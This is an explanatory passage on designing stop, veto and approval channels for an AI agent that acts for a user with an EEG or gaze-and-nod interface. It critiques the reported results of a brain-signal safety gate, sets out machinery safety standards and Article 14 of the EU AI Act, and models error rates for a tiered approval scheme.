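Kim and Parker Jones (2025), in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, address this problem with GUARDIAN, a gate between an EEG decoder and a robot. They tested it on a public set of 5,184 recorded trials in which nine healthy people imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. Kim and Parker Jones assigned these movements to the commands grasp, release, move and rotate.

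Four decoders were trained and then tested on later recordings. They chose the right command in 27% to 46% of trials, compared with 25% by chance, and their confidence scores were far too high. One was right 30% of the time, but its average confidence was 73%.

GUARDIAN halts the robot if any of its checks fails. The first check measures how widely the decoder's probabilities are spread over the four commands. To offset overconfidence, the software mixes them with equal probabilities of 25% each, then calculates the entropy as a share of its maximum:

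normalised entropy = −Σ p log p / log 4

The result is 0 when one command has all the probability and 1 when all four are equally likely. GUARDIAN halts at 0.75 or above. The next check measures signal strength between 20 and 45 cycles a second to detect artefacts such as muscle activity. It fails if the average is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the person's normal level. Another check fails if the favoured command changes three or more times in ten successive readings, which together take about a tenth of a second.

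If the signal passes, GUARDIAN turns the command into a plan and checks that the object is within reach, the robot is in a safe position and the next step is possible. For example, the robot can't release a cup it isn't holding.

Kim and Parker Jones report a "safety rate" of 94% to 97%. This is the share of trials in which GUARDIAN either halted when the decoder was wrong or allowed the command when it was right, not the share of robot actions that were safe. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other published figures.

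| Decoder | Commands decoded correctly | Trials halted | "Safety rate" | Wrong commands among those allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 46% | 52% | 94.2% | 7.9% |
| Riemannian | 30% | 68% | 95.8% | 9.6% |
| Lightweight CNN | 28% | 70% | 96.3% | 9.0% |
| RealIntent | 27% | 71% | 97.0% | 8.3% |

Roughly one in 13 to one in ten of the commands that reached the robot would have been wrong. The decoder with the best safety rate was also the least accurate and had the most halts. With it, a user would get the action she wanted on only about 26% of her attempts. The safety rate also rose from 93.8% to 95.2% over 50 minutes of the test session, while accuracy fell from 48% to 43% and halts increased from 49% to 58% of trials.

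The safety rates are also surprisingly high for decoders this weak. At about 85% confidence, RealIntent was right 23% of the time, and even at about 94% confidence, only 41%. Yet about 92% of the RealIntent commands that GUARDIAN allowed were correct, even though GUARDIAN has no access to what the person intended. Stopping on low confidence alone gave safety rates of at most 57% to 70%, depending on the decoder. The artefact and switching checks can detect a bad recording, but they can't show which clean reading is wrong. The logic check can rule out impossible commands, but Kim and Parker Jones report that it caused the fewest halts.

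At least one published setting also conflicts with the results. For the Riemannian decoder, the software averages the decoder's output with an even spread across the four commands. Even a completely certain output then becomes 62.5% for one command and 12.5% for each of the other three. Its normalised entropy is 0.77, which is above the limit, so GUARDIAN should have halted every trial instead of 68%. Someone needs to reproduce the results before a designer relies on them.

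Even a successful reproduction would not show that GUARDIAN is safe to use. The researchers replayed recordings, so nobody saw a robot make a mistake, became frustrated by a halt or tried again. Every trial also contained one of the four commands, so the test doesn't show how often GUARDIAN would move the robot while its user was resting, talking or thinking about something else. Kim and Parker Jones say that halting so often could make the system hard to use, and they leave user adaptation, mental effort and trust to future studies.

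A payment gate could still check signal quality separately from the answer. If muscle activity obscures the woman's EEG, the gate should hold the payment, however high the decoder's confidence.

### How long to wait

A veto window that matches her average response time is too short. Suppose her refusals take 12 seconds on average, including reading and deciding, with a standard deviation of four seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, a 12-second window misses half of her refusals, a 20-second window misses 2.3% and a 24-second window misses 0.1%. Real response times usually have a longer tail, because she sometimes has to look for the plumber's quote or someone is talking to her.

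A longer window delays every action, including the many she accepts. The system could avoid this by stopping the countdown on a quick signal, such as a short look at "wait" or an error-related potential.

A user's silence is weak evidence of agreement if she may not have heard the announcement. The system could require her to acknowledge it before the countdown starts, which would also show that she is awake and the sensor works. But acknowledging it takes about as much effort as answering yes, so for someone who finds each answer difficult, an approval gate would be safer and no more tiring.

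### A second signal, before or after the answer

An arming signal switches the decoder on just before the answer, as the raised eyebrow and the imagined keyword did in earlier examples. Suppose the decoder stays on for ten seconds after each arming signal, with a 1% chance of registering an accidental yes in that time. If the user armed it by accident twice an hour, an accidental yes would occur about once in 50 hours. If the decoder were always on, it would happen 3.6 times an hour. An interrupt should not need arming, because the robot arm keeps moving while the user gives the arming signal.

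A confirmation after the answer protects best when it uses a different channel, because the same fault is less likely to affect both. If gaze and nod detectors each register a refusal as a yes 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will do so for one refusal in 10,000. But if each detector registers a real yes correctly 95% of the time, only about 90% of the user's approvals will pass both on the first attempt.

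The confirmation should show the user what the first signal selected. *Preview, Accept or Discard* (Berengueres, 2025) tested a related design for people with repetitive strain injury. The user holds down two keys, and the computer draws a curved line from the cursor to the button it predicts they want to click. Pressing the space bar moves to the next prediction. Releasing both keys within 170 milliseconds of each other accepts the click, and releasing them one after the other discards it. The design avoids pointing movements but isn't hands-free, because it still needs up to three fingers.

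In the first test, 13 people used it to reply to an email in a mock-up, and eight others used a trackpad. The new method eliminated clicks and saved about 600 pixels of cursor travel per click, but Berengueres found no clear difference in speed. He takes the lack of wrong clicks as a sign that users kept control, but the first prediction was always correct, so the test didn't show whether they would notice and reject a wrong one.

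A second test with 26 people varied how often the first of three suggestions was right.

| | First suggestion right 95% of the time | First suggestion right a third of the time | Trackpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information rate | 4.8 bits per second | 2.7 bits per second | 4.2 bits per second |
| Key presses or trackpad strokes per target | 1.08 | 2.8 | 1.67 |
| Missed targets | Almost none | About 1 in 20 | About 1 in 11 |

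Even with very good predictions, the speed advantage was small because people still had to check each suggestion. With poor predictions, the method was much slower than the trackpad. One of the three suggestions was always right, so the test did not cover cases where the computer has no good suggestion.

A small difference in release timing can also reverse an answer. Two participants found it hard to learn to discard or to lift both fingers together. Someone who means to accept but lifts one finger late loses the click and can try again, but someone who means to discard and lifts both fingers too quickly triggers a click they didn't want. Berengueres had not added filters against accidental commits. In a hands-free version, a look could open the preview and a nod could accept it, while looking away or doing nothing would discard it.

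### Undoing, grouping and escalating

If an action is truly reversible, the agent can perform it first and let the user undo it. This saves a question each time, but she has to notice the mistake and be able to reach the undo command through her channel. Some "undo" buttons only delay the action. For example, an email program that holds a message for 30 seconds offers a veto window, because she can't take the message back once the recipient has read it. The undo command can also misfire, so she should be able to redo the action.

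Grouping lets one answer cover several proposals. If each proposal has a 1% chance of being bad, a group of ten has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one bad proposal (1 − 0.99¹⁰), so a no is more likely to be justified. But the user has to find the bad proposal among nine good ones, and a no delays all ten. Groups work best when the items are similar and cheap, and when a no opens the list so that she can remove one item. If nine bus tickets were grouped with a transfer to a new account, she could easily miss the transfer, which most needs her attention.

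Escalation moves a decision to a channel that carries more information. The agent might wait until the user can speak at length, spell a correction or go through the documents with someone she trusts. She can then answer "yes, but from the other account". Escalation takes longer, and involving another person somewhat reduces her privacy and independence. Good reasons to escalate include conflicting signals, repeated abstentions and a large or unusual payment.

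### What machinery standards demand of a stop

Engineers have long had rules for a one-bit command that must work. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines the emergency stop as a function that a person triggers with a single action. The stop must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing. The person must not have to consider the consequences before using it. A deliberate reset after a stop must not restart the machine, which needs a separate start command.

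An AI agent could follow most of these rules. When the woman says "stop", the agent should stay stopped until she deliberately releases it, and then wait for a new instruction before continuing. But a brain decoder would not qualify as an emergency stop device under the standard, which defines such a device as a "manually actuated control device". A decoder that needs recalibration every morning would also fail the requirement to be available at all times.

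A related standard, ISO 13849-1, rates how reliably a machine's control system performs a safety function. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) lists the standard's five performance levels, each corresponding to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
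| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The figures in years are for a machine that runs continuously. A revised edition of the standard calls the measure an average frequency. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, says this change has no technical effect.

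Hauke and colleagues explain that the machine's risk assessment must set an appropriate level for an emergency stop, and that the definition of an emergency stop does not itself require a particular one. Leuze, a manufacturer of safety sensors, gives level c as the minimum.

These levels can be compared only roughly with decoder errors, because the standard counts failures of the control equipment, whether or not anyone needs it at that moment, while decoder studies count missed attempts. At its stricter setting, Candrea and colleagues' implant missed 5.1% of attempted clicks. If a user needed to stop a machine once a day, that rate would mean 0.051/24 = 0.0021 missed stops per hour, about 700 times the upper limit for level c and 21 times the limit for level a, the weakest.

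To stay below the level c limit with one stop a day, the decoder could miss at most about one attempt in 14,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 42,000 attempts without a miss. The implant study fell far short of that number. A person whose channel changes from week to week could not complete such a test before its results were out of date.

The required level also depends on the person, and people who depend most on a decoder may need the most reliable protection. The standard's risk graph sets the level by how severe an injury could be, how often or how long someone is exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. A robot arm carrying hot tea over the lap of someone who can't move could cause a serious injury that she has no way to avoid. The required level is then d if her exposure is rare and short, and e if it is frequent or long. The standard allows one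 level less if a hazardous event is unlikely.

ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as an additional measure that must not replace other safeguards. A robot arm serving a hot drink can have limits on its speed and force, carry a cup with a lid, and use a sensor that stops it near the user's body. A brain signal can then add some control without being the only thing that prevents a burn.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

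Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot problems
- remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output
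- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure

A yes-or-no channel mainly helps with the last two points. The first three depend on what the system shows the person and how well the person understands it. Article 14 sets no maximum error rate or response time for a stop command, so a hands-free channel could in principle count as a "similar procedure". But a provider would struggle to call oversight effective if the system missed one in four stop commands.

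The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to National Law Review, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring or credit assessment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. For machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendment, explains that the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules.

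An assistant that pays household bills does not obviously belong to any high-risk category, so Article 14 may not cover the woman's agent. It might cover her decoder, which infers a yes from EEG, because the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and defines it to include inferring a person's intentions from biometric data. However, lawmakers were probably not thinking of someone using a decoder to communicate. If the decoder is a medical device, it could also come under the rules for regulated products.

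### A design for 200 proposals a day

Suppose the woman's agent makes 200 proposals a day and 1% of them are bad. Over 100 days, it makes 20,000 proposals, 200 of them bad. If she spent a minute on each proposal, she would need three hours and 20 minutes a day. The system therefore sorts the proposals by how easily she could reverse them and how much harm they could do.

- **Easily undone**: filing mail or drafting a reply. The agent acts without asking and shows her a grouped list in the evening. She finds and reverses half of the mistakes.
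- **Undone with some effort**: a refundable booking or a small order. The agent announces the action and allows 20 seconds for a veto. She recognises 70% of the bad proposals, and her gaze signal works in 95% of those cases. It also blocks 1% of acceptable proposals by accident.
- **Hard to reverse**: a payment to an account she has paid before. She looks at an "answer" button to arm the system, looks at "yes" and confirms with a nod. She recognises 80% of the bad proposals. Gaze and nods each register a real yes 95% of the time. If either is missing, the agent asks once more and then holds the payment.
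- **Severe**: a payment to a new account or of more than 1,000 euros. The agent holds it until the evening, when she reads the original documents and says the payee and amount aloud. She recognises 90% of the bad proposals, and the system wrongly holds 2% of the good ones.

All these rates are assumptions, and so is the split of bad proposals between the classes. No study has measured them together in one person.

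| Class | Proposals in 100 days | Bad ones | Default on silence | Bad actions that remain | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily undone | 14,000 | 100 | Proceed | 50 | 0 |
| Undone with some effort | 4,500 | 60 | Proceed | 20 | 44 |
| Hard to reverse | 1,200 | 30 | Hold | 6 | 11 |
| Severe | 300 | 10 | Hold | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 20,000 | 200 | | 77 | 61 |

In the veto class, she refuses 42 of the 60 bad proposals, and the channel detects 40 of those refusals. It also wrongly blocks 44 of the 4,440 good proposals. By the break-even rule, the window is worthwhile if an unwanted action is at least 1.1 times as bad for her as a wrong block.

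For payments that are hard to reverse, the channel causes almost none of the remaining mistakes. The chance that gaze and nod both turn one of her 24 refusals into a yes is negligible if their errors are independent. The six bad payments go out because she approves them. A good payment passes both signals 90.25% of the time, so 114 of the 1,170 fail on the first attempt and 11 still fail after the second.

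If the rates from the veto class applied throughout, a single veto window for all 200 proposals would leave 67 bad actions, ten fewer than the sorted design, and cause 198 wrong blocks. But about 13 of the 67 would be severe or hard to reverse, compared with seven in the sorted design. She would also have to listen to 200 announcements a day, which would probably make her less attentive than assumed here.

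The sorted design takes about 40 minutes a day if she spends three minutes on the evening list, ten seconds on each veto window, 70 seconds on each ordinary payment and five minutes on each severe one. That might be too much for someone who tires quickly. She could let the agent pay fixed bills such as rent automatically, within limits she sets beforehand.

If repeated approvals made her as inattentive as the testers in the permission-prompt experiment, 26 of the 30 bad ordinary payments would go out instead of six. If the sorting rule put one in ten of the 40 most harmful bad proposals into the "easily undone" class, four would go ahead without a question. The rule should therefore use facts that ordinary software can check, such as whether the account number is new, instead of the agent's own opinion of the risk. A forged invoice from "the plumber" with a different account number would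 then go to the evening review.

Even if everything works as assumed, one severe mistake gets through every 100 days, or three to four a year. A daily spending limit at her bank would cap the loss from each one, even if she, the agent and the decoder all made the same mistake.
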